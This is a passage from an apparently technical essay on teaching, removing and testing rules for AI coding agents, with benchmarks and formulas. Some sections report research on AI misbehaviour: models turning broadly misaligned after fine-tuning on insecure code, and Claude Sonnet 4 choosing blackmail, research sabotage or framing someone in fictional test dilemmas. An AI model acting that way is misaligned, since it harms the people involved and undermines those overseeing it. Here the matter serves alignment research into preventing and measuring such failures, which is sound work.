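The model therefore has to learn the rule's scope from the training examples. Suppose a model is trained on 100 projects that all call `bundle`, and pinning version 2 is the right answer each time. A model that pins version 2 in every project fits these examples as well as one that checks for `bundle`. Adding questions about history would not help, because the first model can answer those correctly too. The training data have to include projects that use the same library without calling `bundle`.

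### Training on cases where the rule should stay silent

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, built a method called C3PO around this problem. It starts from one sentence of feedback and uses GPT-4 to write most of the training prompts. For the feedback that specific Python coding questions should get only a code snippet, the prompts look like this:

| Type of prompt | Example | Desired answer |
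|---|---|---|
| In-scope | Write a basic Queue class in Python. | Follows the feedback |
| Near-scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP? | Same as before training |
| Out-of-scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | Same as before training |

The near-scope prompts are near-miss cases. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection and are the same whatever the feedback.

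For each in-scope prompt, the model writes its ordinary answer, y⁻, and then revises it to follow the feedback, which gives y⁺. For the other prompts, C3PO keeps the ordinary answer as the training target. It then minimizes a combined loss:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope)

The in-scope term uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For one pair, it is

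−log σ( log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the original model's probability for the same answer, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the ordinary one, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

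The other two terms are ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) losses. Each averages −log π(y), where y is the original model's answer, so the loss grows if the trained model becomes less likely to give that answer. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms.

Stephan and colleagues also show that, at one setting of the preference term's strength, the best possible result is a model that answers in-scope prompts exactly as the original model would when told to revise. The training therefore can't correct a model that misunderstands the feedback.

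They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 pieces of feedback. Each answer got a score from −1 to 1 for how much better it followed the feedback than the original model's answer did. S_in is the average score on in-scope prompts. S_out is the average absolute score on the other prompts, so a change in either direction counts as overgeneralization. The overall score is (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2.

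| Method | S_in (higher is better) | S_out (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, with near-scope and out-of-scope prompts added | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Preference term alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
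| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

A model that ignored the feedback would score 0 on both measures and 0.5 overall, so training with the preference term alone was worse than doing nothing. The resulting model followed the feedback less well than C3PO did even in scope. This may be because DPO rewards only the gap between two answers, which a model can widen while making both less likely. The SFT terms may keep the model closer to sensible text.

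Putting the feedback in the prompt gave the best adherence and some of the worst overgeneralization. But in that test, only a small model's own judgement determined when the feedback applied. A text store that left the feedback out of irrelevant prompts would have been a stronger baseline. The test prompts also came from the same categories as the training prompts, so the scores don't show how well the learned scope holds in new types of situation.

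Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, which required the trained model to match the original's probabilities for every possible next word outside the scope. This brought the rule closer to having no effect there, but it also substantially reduced adherence inside the scope.

Whether the model applied the pin only where it belongs would depend on the near-scope prompts, of which C3PO used 960 for each piece of feedback. If the agent's note says only "Pin this library at version 2", GPT-4 might write near-scope prompts about other libraries. Training would then teach the model to pin version 2 in every project that uses the library, including the unrelated repository. The missing condition causes the same error as in a text store, but nobody can fix it by editing a line.

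### When training spreads too far

C3PO's examples show where a rule applies without explaining why. Later research found that models can infer a far wider scope from examples than anyone intended.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model must have learned something besides how to write the code.

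*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect holds across model families and sizes, and with just a single rank-1 adapter. Even the smallest possible adapter can therefore change behaviour on almost any subject.

Researchers disagree about why the behaviour spreads. One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about their author. Someone who writes dangerous code without warning is probably careless or malicious about other things, so the model shifts towards behaving like that kind of author in every context. A competing explanation is that some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

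Nadaf tested these accounts on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the words were identical, any difference in the hidden states reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference in four unrelated domains. The directions from different domains overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would, even before the model was trained on bad advice.

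Nadaf then removed those shared directions from the hidden states throughout a fine-tuning run. Removing a direction is like setting one coordinate to zero, so (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model that never had the bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

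This favours the idea that training draws on the model's existing picture of the speaker. So does the finding that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains caused more misalignment. But Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs did not reproduce the difference between insecure and educational code. The insecure versions gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%. The difference in intent showed up only in the direction of the first training step.

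Removing the directions also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so it does not help a developer who wants the agent to keep the rule.

Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to help either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules. Among the runs that fitted the narrow data well, they found none that behaved better elsewhere than others with the same fit. They also found that a model's hidden states on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could be used to predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. If this holds more widely, a developer could estimate where a planned rule will spread and write extra training examples for those situations.

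Most learned rules are not harmful advice, and the pin is unlikely to turn a coding agent against its user. A milder version of the same effect is still plausible. If the model treats examples as evidence about their author, a hundred examples of staying on an old version could make it less likely to upgrade anything. Testing for this would require comparing the trained model's choices on other libraries with the original model's. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* likewise argues for measuring the change from the base model, since a single score after training doesn't separate new faults from those the base model already had.

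### When training stays too narrow

Training can also teach a model to behave well only in situations like the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found this while trying to correct Anthropic's models (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of runs.

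They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers to such dilemmas with an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training on the answers. The new answers explained why the assistant refused, and the rate fell to about 3%, then to about 1% with 85 million tokens of this data.

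A quite different dataset, made up of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, did as well with 3 million tokens. The assistant takes no actions itself, so the examples look little like the tests. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

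The difference was larger in separate automated audits, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice performed best. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it removes the visible symptom and leaves the wider problem harder to detect.

Reasons probably help a rule generalize, but examples that force the model to learn something other than the layout of the test may help too. The comparison of 15% with 3% supports the benefit of reasons on the original test. The audits are less clear, because the larger test-like dataset appears to have included reasons as well. The advice data also differed in who faced the dilemma and how carefully Claude had revised the answers.

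Other results from the same work show that a model's good behaviour can partly depend on irrelevant features, such as a name or the format of a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its earlier safety training had consisted mostly of chats without tools. When the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to such training, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, although it never needed the tools.

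Examples alone may not determine a rule's scope. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing the principles that the models should follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with the same fine-tuning could adopt different values, because the earlier documents changed how they generalised from the examples.

Narrow learning remained a problem at the end of 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

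However, there is some evidence that fixes of this kind can carry over beyond the cases used to find them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark outside the search, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could try many methods and keep the best, which may explain part of the success. A developer still has to check each fix on cases that weren't used to find it.

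The training examples for the pin should explain that the project stays on version 2 because its build calls `bundle`, which version 3 lacks. A model that learns this connection might check for the function in a new repository. If the examples give only the version numbers, they don't show whether the pin depends on the library, the project's name or something else they share.

### Detaching an adapter and reversing an edit

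Version 3.1 makes the pin obsolete, so the developer now has to remove the trained rule. This is easiest if they kept the rule in its own LoRA adapter, because detaching the adapter restores the original weights exactly and the original behaviour in every situation.

This also works with several rules if the developer trained each adapter separately on the same original model. With corrections Δ₁ and Δ₂ attached, the weights are W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and removing the first rule leaves exactly W + Δ₂. Stephan and colleagues tested such sums on ten pairs of feedback and found almost no loss of adherence and no extra overgeneralization. Ten pairs are weak evidence about a store of several hundred rules, where many small corrections would act on every input at once.

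*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a 2026 method listed by Anthropic, applies a similar idea before fine-tuning. It isolates dual-use knowledge (useful for both good and harmful purposes) in modules that a developer can switch on or off. This requires knowing what to isolate before the main training, which isn't possible when an agent learns rules from its own mistakes.

Reversing an edit to the model's own weights is harder once other changes have followed. Suppose one weight is 1.0 and an edit for the pin raises it to 1.3. A later edit for another rule adds 0.2 to reach the 1.5 that rule requires. Subtracting the first edit then gives 1.2, which is neither the original value nor the one required by the later rule. Restoring a copy saved before the first edit would remove the pin completely, but it would also remove the later rule, so the developer would have to redo every later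 edit. Adapters have the same problem if somebody trained one while another was attached.

### Unlearning without a record to undo

If the developer has no separate adapter or saved copy, the remaining option is *unlearning*, further training meant to stop a model from giving certain answers. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It minimizes log P(y | x) to make the unwanted answer y to prompt x less likely.

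This loss has no lower limit. Cutting the answer's probability from 50% to 5% reduces it by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 5% to 0.5%. Training can go on changing the weights long after the answer has become too rare to matter. A gentler alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimizes

(2/β) · log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

where P₀ is the probability before unlearning and β sets the shape of the curve. With β = 1, the loss starts at 1.39, falls to 0.19 when the answer is a tenth as likely, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Further reductions gain almost nothing, so training has less reason to keep damaging the model.

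In *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer removes old knowledge and adds new knowledge together. They define a conflict as a zero or negative dot product between the gradients of the learning loss and the forgetting loss. If the data to learn and the data to forget were identical, the two losses would be exact opposites and would cancel. They prove that conflicts also occur whenever the two datasets are similar enough.

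The pin shows how this can happen even when the answers differ. Suppose the model has to unlearn "Install version 2" and learn "Install version 3.1" for the same request. The two goals are compatible at the version number, since making "3.1" more likely helps make "2" less likely. But they conflict on the shared words "Install version", because unlearning also lowers their probability while editing raises it.

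Their system, LOKA, avoids this by keeping changes in a codebook of several copies of one layer:

1. It groups related pieces of knowledge by their embeddings and assigns each group to a copy.
2. It trains the copy on both goals for one pass through the data and records how often their gradients conflict.
3. If conflicts are common, it trains separate copies for learning and forgetting. Otherwise, one copy serves both.
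4. When a prompt arrives, a small classifier decides whether it concerns any of the updated knowledge. If so, LOKA swaps in the closest copy. If not, the original layer runs as usual.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented writers. The model had to forget 20 writers and learn new answers about 20 others. The truth ratio below compares the likelihood of wrong answers to that of the correct answer, so a higher value means more forgetting. The retained score measures how well the model still answers questions it should remember. The last column shows how well an attacker can tell whether the model was trained on a given text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

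| Method, Mistral-7B | Truth ratio | Retained score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Joint fine-tuning (LLM-Surgery) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| GRACE, with a refusal as the new answer | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| LOKA | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

Gradient ascent removed little of the target knowledge and destroyed most of what the model should have kept. NPO did less damage but barely changed the truth ratio, and GRACE did not change it at all because reworded questions fell outside its radii. LOKA performed much better than the other three methods.

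Separating the goals seems to matter. Training Llama 3 directly on both, without any of LOKA's components, gave an editing score of 0.99 but a truth ratio of 0.30, lower than the original model's 0.42. The model learned the new answers but also became more confident in the old ones it was supposed to forget.

Zhang and colleagues count a lower attacker's score as better, but an attacker can exploit a score far below 0.5 by reversing every guess. Against LOKA, this would give a score of 0.74, nearly as high as before unlearning. With Llama 3, the score was 0.53 before unlearning, close to guessing, and 0.24 after LOKA, so LOKA seems to have made the forgotten texts easier to pick out on that model.

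More important for a learned rule, LOKA leaves the old knowledge in the original weights and adds a gate that controls when it is suppressed. If the classifier fails to recognise a prompt, the original layer runs and the old answer can come back. One advantage is that switching off the codebook restores the model exactly.

### How much of a removed behaviour remains

Low scores after unlearning can mean that the behaviour has gone or that the usual prompts no longer bring it out. Nadaf tried three edits to the weights after training, and none removed the disposition to misbehave. In the clearest case, misaligned answers returned at the same injected dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the signal carrying the behaviour had re-formed inside the part of the hidden state the edit was supposed to clear.

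Steering can restore one trait while leaving much of the misaligned behaviour in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Adding a vector for honesty while the model wrote lowered this to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, so at least half of the misaligned answers remained. On a separate honesty test, however, the steered model did better than the model had before the bad training.

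Both studies concern broad misbehaviour, which may be harder to remove than one rule about a library, but they suggest that a developer should not accept a few clean answers as proof that a rule is gone. To test the pin more strictly, the developer could ask for version advice in many different wordings, including some that hint at the old answer, and compare the results with those of a model that never learned the rule. The developer should repeat the comparison after any further fine-tuning, in case the old behaviour comes back.

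### Which rules to put in the weights

A developer can delete a text rule or a row in INLAY's table exactly. Once a rule is trained into the weights, the developer can delete it exactly only if it is in an adapter that has been kept separate, so training needs some other advantage to justify it.

The main benefit of training a rule into the weights is that it works without retrieval, so it takes up no room in the prompt and a search can't miss it. This matters for habits that an agent needs in situations nobody could list. "Read the whole error message before trying again" is a good candidate. It is right in nearly every project, so there are few similar cases where the agent shouldn't apply it, and it will probably stay right for as long as the developer uses the model. The developer can also write hundreds of varied examples of it, with reasons.

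The pin has none of these qualities. It applies to a few repositories, it comes from a single failed build, and it expires when the library's maintainers publish a new release. A developer would also have to train it into each new model and test it again. New models arrive every few months, so the pin might need retraining more often than the agent uses it.

A developer can use both stores, though. They could train the agent in the general habit of checking what a build calls before choosing a version, and leave the facts about `bundle` in a note. If the habit spreads too far, the agent wastes a little time on unnecessary checks, and if the facts change, somebody edits the note. It makes sense to write even the habit as text first, record where it helps and where it does harm, and use those cases as training data later. The developer should then train the habit as a separate adapter and keep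 the original weights.

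## Testing for false activation

A test for false activation, like the training data for a rule, must include situations where the rule should have no effect. The tester compares the agent's behavior in those situations with and without the rule.

### Four kinds of test case

The test combines in-scope, near-miss and unrelated cases with regression cases, which are tasks that the agent already solved without the rule and must still solve with it. A test for the pin might include these:

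| Kind | Situation | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Set up this project" in the first repository, while version 3 is the newest release | Version 2 |
| In-scope | "Get everything ready for Friday's release" in another project whose build calls `bundle` | Version 2 |
| Near-miss | "Set up this project" in a copy of the first repository whose build script no longer calls `bundle` | Newest release |
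| Near-miss | "Set up this project" in the first repository, after version 3.1 has come out | Version 3.1 |
| Unrelated | "Rename the columns in this spreadsheet" | Same as without the rule |
| Regression | "Set up this project" in the unrelated repository that needs version 3, where the agent's build used to pass | Version 3, and the build still passes |

The regression case is also a near miss. Regression cases come from the agent's own history, so they can include situations nobody thought of when writing the rule.

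The documentation for Agent Skills, a skill file format that several agent frameworks use, describes near misses as the most valuable negative cases. For positive cases, it recommends requests where the skill would help but the wording doesn't make that obvious. Almost any description will match a request that names the skill's purpose, so the Friday request tests more than "Pin the library" would.

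*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should act on a user's preference, keeps the preference and the request fixed and changes only the situation. Similarly, the two copies of the repository in the table's first near miss differ in only one line, so a gate that tells them apart must depend on that line. With two unrelated repositories, a gate could give the right answer based on an irrelevant difference, such as the project's name.

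The tester should label each case by checking which of the two versions builds. Labels taken from the rule's written condition can show whether the gate follows that condition, but not whether the condition is right. For example, if a project calls `bundle` through a second script, a search of the build script won't find the call, but the build will still break on version 3.

### Benchmarks where the rule always applies

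Singh found that out-of-scope cases matter a great deal while trying to improve the gate of INLAY, the editor that stores each edit as a row in a table. On MQuAKE-CF, a set of questions that each require several facts, gating lowered accuracy by up to 15.87 points. The gate relied on a verifier, a model that scores how well a stored edit matches the question. Recalibrating the verifier's threshold reduced the rate of wrong firings only from 18.33% to 18.22%. Raising the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 didn't change any decisions, because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97.

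Singh calls such a verifier saturated. Suppose it gives the best match a score of 0.99 and four unrelated edits 0.98 each. The 0.99 is weak evidence of a match, because the unrelated edits score almost as high. A threshold can't separate right matches from wrong ones when both get the same scores.

The spread of the scores was more informative. Singh trained a small classifier on features such as how far the best match scored above the runner-up. On a dataset it had never seen, the classifier ranked a reliable match above an unreliable one 95.6% of the time. Using it raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the three input formats.

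Singh then measured how much a perfect gate could improve accuracy. For each of 1,689 queries from three datasets, the system carried out every available action: reciting the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved evidence, and abstaining, which leaves the model to answer from its own knowledge. An *oracle router* picked the best action for each query in hindsight. Singh compared it with a fixed policy that recited the stored answer whenever the input format allowed it and otherwise reasoned from the evidence. Both got 78.74% right overall, and they tied in all nine combinations of dataset and input format. Abstaining produced the right answer for only 19 queries, and another action also worked for each of those.

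The tie follows from the benchmarks' design. Every question required the answer after the edit, so an edit always applied, the model's original answer was always wrong, and no gate could do better than always firing. Singh concludes that the 15.9 points came from undoing the harm of the earlier gates, since the fixed policy did just as well without any training.

To add the missing cases, Singh removed the matching edit from the table for about half the queries, which made abstaining the right choice. The oracle's lead over the fixed policy rose from zero to 4.2 points overall, with a lead of 7.85 points on the altered queries and 0.25 on the rest. Abstaining was the only successful action for 52 queries. These results support Singh's explanation, but they are a poor guide to how much a gate matters in practice, because the altered queries were not written to resemble the remaining edits.

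CounterFact includes both edited questions and neighbouring questions whose answers should stay the same, and INLAY's own locality scores come from the neighbouring ones. Singh therefore goes too far in claiming that current editing benchmarks cannot measure the scope decision at all. However, accuracy on edited questions alone can't show whether a gate stays shut when it should. A test of the pin that uses only projects calling `bundle` has the same limitation.

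### Recording both firing and behaviour

The tester runs every case with the rule in the store and again without it, keeping everything else the same. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that starts each run in a clean context, because text left over from one test can affect the next. The tool can also have a second agent compare the results without being told which run had the skill.

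A rule can have an effect at several points. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, separates five levels: exposure (the agent can see that the skill exists), retrieval (a search ranks it highly), activation (its text enters the prompt), use (the agent follows it) and outcome. A log of the gate's decisions covers activation. To measure use and outcome, the tester must record what the agent did, such as which version it installed, which files it changed, how many steps it took and whether the build passed.

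For a near-miss case, the two records can combine in four ways:

| Gate | Behaviour | Likely explanation | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Changes | The agent read the note and pinned version 2 | The condition or the gate |
| Fires | Stays the same | The agent read the note, checked the build script and ignored the note | The gate, if the extra reading is costly or a weaker model might obey the note |
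| Stays shut | Changes | The note's title swayed the agent, or the runs differed by chance | The title, once repeated runs have ruled out chance |
| Stays shut | Stays the same | The rule was silent | Nothing |

A tester who checked only the gate's log would miss the case in the third row and count the second as harm, while one who checked only the agent's behaviour would conclude from the second row that the gate works.

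The third row needs an extra run in which the agent sees the rule's title but can't open the note. If the only comparison is with a run that lacks both the title and the full text, the tester can't tell which of them made the difference. Zhang gives the example of a library whose descriptions improve every task while the skills themselves are useless. A tester who compared only runs with and without the whole library would attribute the improvement to the skills.

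How strict a gate should be also depends on the level. *Signals and Queries* (2026), on finding relevant context efficiently, argues that a search over skill descriptions should lean towards including too many. An irrelevant description adds only tens of tokens, and the agent can dismiss it after a sentence, but the agent can't invoke a skill whose description it never sees. This argument leaves out the possibility that an irrelevant description distracts the agent, which a tester can check for by looking for cases in the third row.

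Pass rates can hide most changes in behaviour. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 software tasks, once with a skill written for the task and once without. The average pass rate rose by 0.3 points with the skill, and the pass rate did not change on 45 of the tasks. A program that compared the two records of each task found 696 differences and attached 522 labels marking recognisable effects of the skill.

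Some of those effects resemble the false activation of the pin. About 184 labels mark cases where the agent copied a literal string from the skill, such as a version pin, into a project where it is incompatible. About 99 more mark unrequested content. Most of the 522 labels came from the 37 tasks where the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without help, so the pass rate had little room to rise.

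Records of behaviour also have gaps. In the one task where the pass rate fell, from 100% to 80%, the skill ended with a step to commit and document the work. The agent stopped there and skipped the checks it had otherwise run. None of the program's five labels covered this, so the failure showed up only in the pass rate.

Zhou and colleagues had no human-labelled examples to check the program against, and ran each version only once. They also didn't compare two runs without a skill, which would have shown how many of the 696 differences arise by chance.

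### Separating an effect from chance

Suppose a rule has no effect, and the agent solves a certain task half the time with or without it. In a pair of independent runs, one without the rule and one with it, the chance that only the run without the rule succeeds is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A tester who counts such pairs as harm will wrongly blame the rule in about a quarter of all pairs. In general, the expected share of such pairs is μ₀(1 − μ₁), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the success rates without and with the rule. Some of the 43 losses that *Skill or Skip?* counted among its 513 pairs may therefore be due to chance.

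Zhang calculates that even with three runs of each version, the rule would appear to make 34% of such tasks worse. Adding tasks makes this wrong figure more stable but no closer to zero.

One remedy is to compare two sets of runs without the rule to see how much the agent's results vary on their own. If those sets differ on 20% of tasks, a 22% difference between runs with and without the rule is weak evidence that the rule had an effect. Zhang also suggests calculating a confidence interval for each task's change in success rate, then reporting the share of tasks that got worse (the whole interval is below zero) and the share that may have got worse (only part of it is). None of the studies in the review reported either figure.

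Recording whether the agent does what the rule recommends can reduce the number of runs needed. A build may fail for many reasons, but without the note, the agent has little reason to install version 2 in the near-miss repository. If the note makes it do so in 30% of runs, there is a 97% chance of seeing this at least once in ten runs.

The tester should not look only at the runs where the gate fired, because the agent's choice of when to use a skill can bias the result. In another of Zhang's examples, an agent that succeeds half the time happens to open a useless skill only in runs that would succeed anyway. Those runs all succeed, while only 50% of independent runs of the same tasks without the skill do, so the skill seems to add 50 percentage points. The bias can also go the other way, since good notes will look harmful if an agent consults them mainly when it is in trouble.

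When deciding whether to include the rule in the store, the tester can avoid this bias by comparing all runs of each case. To measure the effect of reading the note, the tester can save the agent's state just before it would open the note, then continue from there several times with the note and several times without it.

### What an error rate means in everyday use

A gate that does well in a test can still be wrong most of the times it fires, because most tasks lie outside any one rule's scope. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, 20 of which are in the rule's scope. The gate fires on 95% of the in-scope tasks (its *recall*) and on 5% of the others, so it fires correctly 19 times and incorrectly 49 times. Its *precision*, the share of firings that are correct, is 19/68, or 28%.

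In a test with 20 in-scope and 20 out-of-scope cases, the same gate would fire rightly 19 times and wrongly once, for a precision of 95%. The general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of tasks in scope, r is the recall and f is the rate of wrong firing on other tasks. With π at 2%, the gate would need an f of about 0.2% to reach 90% precision. That allows only two wrong firings in 980 tasks.

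The value of f depends on which out-of-scope tasks the agent meets. If 30 of the 980 are near misses, and the gate fires on half of those and on 0.2% of the 950 unrelated tasks, it fires wrongly about 17 times and its precision is 53%. If the tester instead estimated f from 50 near misses and 50 unrelated tasks, the estimate would be 25%, which implies about 245 wrong firings in the 980 tasks. Near misses should make up much of a test because they reveal the most faults, but the tester should report their error rate separately and weight it by how common they are in real use.

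Small error rates also add up across a store of rules. If 50 rules each misfire independently on 1% of tasks, at least one rule will misfire on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of tasks. Keeping that share below 5% would require each rule to misfire on only about 0.1% of tasks. Misfires may cluster, because rules about the same library tend to activate on the same requests. Fewer tasks would then be affected, but some would trigger several wrong rules at once.

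Showing that an error rate is this low takes many test cases. A gate that misfires on 1% of tasks still has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 random tasks. Having no mistakes on 300 tasks therefore supports a rate below about 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Running an agent twice on each of those tasks would take a lot of compute. But when a closed gate keeps every trace of the rule out of the prompt, the agent's input is the same as if the rule didn't exist. The tester can then run the gate alone on thousands of recorded tasks and do paired agent runs only on a smaller set, including the tasks where the gate fires. This shortcut doesn't work for skills whose descriptions are always in the prompt.

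### Choosing among similar skills

*SkillCoach* tests what happens when an agent has to find the right skill among others. It uses 50 tasks that agents rarely solve without the right skills. In one setting, the library contains only those skills. In the other, it also contains two distractors that are unrelated to the task and three that resemble the right skills but don't apply.

The selection score compares the set of skills that the agent selected, S, with the set it needed, G:

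score = 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|)

An agent that needs one skill and selects it along with one distractor scores 2/3. If no skill applies, the agent scores 1 for selecting nothing and 0 otherwise. Results for five of the seven models were:

| Model | Tasks solved, right skills only | Tasks solved, with distractors | Selection, right skills only | Selection, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 80% | 100 | 90 |
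| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 76% | 100 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 70% | 98 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66% | 54% | 92 | 86 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18% | 14% | 92 | 44 |

One task is worth two percentage points, so the smaller drops in tasks solved may be due to chance. Gemini's selection score fell by 20 points, but it solved only one task fewer. One possible reason is that *SkillCoach* counts a skill as selected once the agent reads its file. An agent that opens a similar skill, sees that it doesn't apply and closes it gets the same penalty as one that follows it, so the first two rows of the earlier table, where the gate fires, count as the same error.

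Each of the 50 tasks also needs at least one skill, so the part of the score that rewards selecting nothing never applies. A separate experiment included requests that needed no skill. Models could search a library and read its skills before giving a final list of the ones they would use. Most models usually selected nothing when no skill was needed, even if the library contained related ones.

Picking exactly the right skills was harder. GPT-5.5's selection score was 0.84 with 50 unrelated distractors but 0.59 with 50 very similar ones. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 0.87 to 0.71, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 0.70 to 0.46. As the library grew, DeepSeek's score had dropped at least 0.10 below its starting score by 27 distractors, and Opus's by 195. With 50,000 distractors, Opus found none of the right skills for 40% of requests. The reported failure rates at the largest sizes are all multiples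 of 10%, so they may come from as few as ten requests.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can choose skills poorly without solving fewer tasks. The study gave two agents libraries of 5 to 100 skills and recorded which skills they inspected or invoked. From the smallest library to the largest, precision fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the share of tasks solved went from 36.4% to 39.3%. With 100 skills, Gemini's precision was 0.7%. An agent that opened all 100 on a task with one right skill would have a precision of 1%, so Gemini may have been looking through most of the files. Reading them used tokens but apparently did little harm to the results.

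The choice of tasks may explain why distractors mattered more in *SkillCoach*. The right skills raised success on its test tasks by an average of 50.8 points, compared with 13.4 points across the tasks in SkillsBench, the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used. An agent that can often manage without a skill loses less by choosing the wrong one. For the same reason, a test of tasks that the agent finds easy can make a bad gate look harmless.

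### When a relevant skill does harm

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from skills by running Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two skill benchmarks, changing only the skill and keeping the task, model and tests the same. For each benchmark skill, they added up to five public skills with similar descriptions. They attributed a failure to a skill if the agent failed with it but passed without any skill or with a different one.

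After they had read the records and removed doubtful and duplicate cases, 125 failures remained:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the required work was wrong, missing or never finished | 86 |
| The agent put the result in the wrong place | 24 |
| The skill led to a software environment that didn't match the one used for testing | 13 |
| The skill should not have been applied to the task | 2 |

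They also found 182 cases where the agent passed in both runs but the skill increased both token use and time, at least one of which more than doubled. The most common reason, in 67 cases, was excessive checking after the work was done.

The two failures in the last row don't show that false activation is rare, because the study gave the agent few chances to apply a skill to the wrong kind of task. Dong and colleagues chose skills whose descriptions closely matched that of the skill meant for each task, and the agent could decline to load them. The study can show what goes wrong with relevant skills, but not how often a gate would fire on the unrelated tasks that make up most of an agent's work.

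The evidence of harm is also weaker for some failures than for others. In 38 of the 125, the agent passed without a skill, so the skill probably caused the failure. In the other 87, the agent passed with a different skill. When the same failure appeared in both comparisons, Dong and colleagues kept the one with no skill, so in most of the 87 the agent had probably failed without a skill too. Those skills may have been less useful than the alternative rather than harmful. Chance may also explain some of the failures, because the method selects pairs in which one run failed and another passed.

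Many of the 86 failures in the first row still involve scope, but on a smaller scale. In one task, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, it divided net exports by GDP but did not multiply by 100, so every figure was 100 times too small. The skill suited the task but gave the answer in the wrong form. A skill file can contain dozens of instructions, each with its own scope, and a test that checks only whether the agent should have opened the file will miss this kind of error.

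Jiang and colleagues also looked at how agents apply their skills. They compared 528 matched sets of three runs: one without any record of past work, one with cleaned-up notes from earlier attempts, and one with a skill written from the same attempts. A language model then gave each run one of 12 labels for the main reason it succeeded or failed. It attributed the result to the agent misapplying or ignoring the guidance in 10.0% of the runs with a skill, compared with 0.8% of the runs without one.

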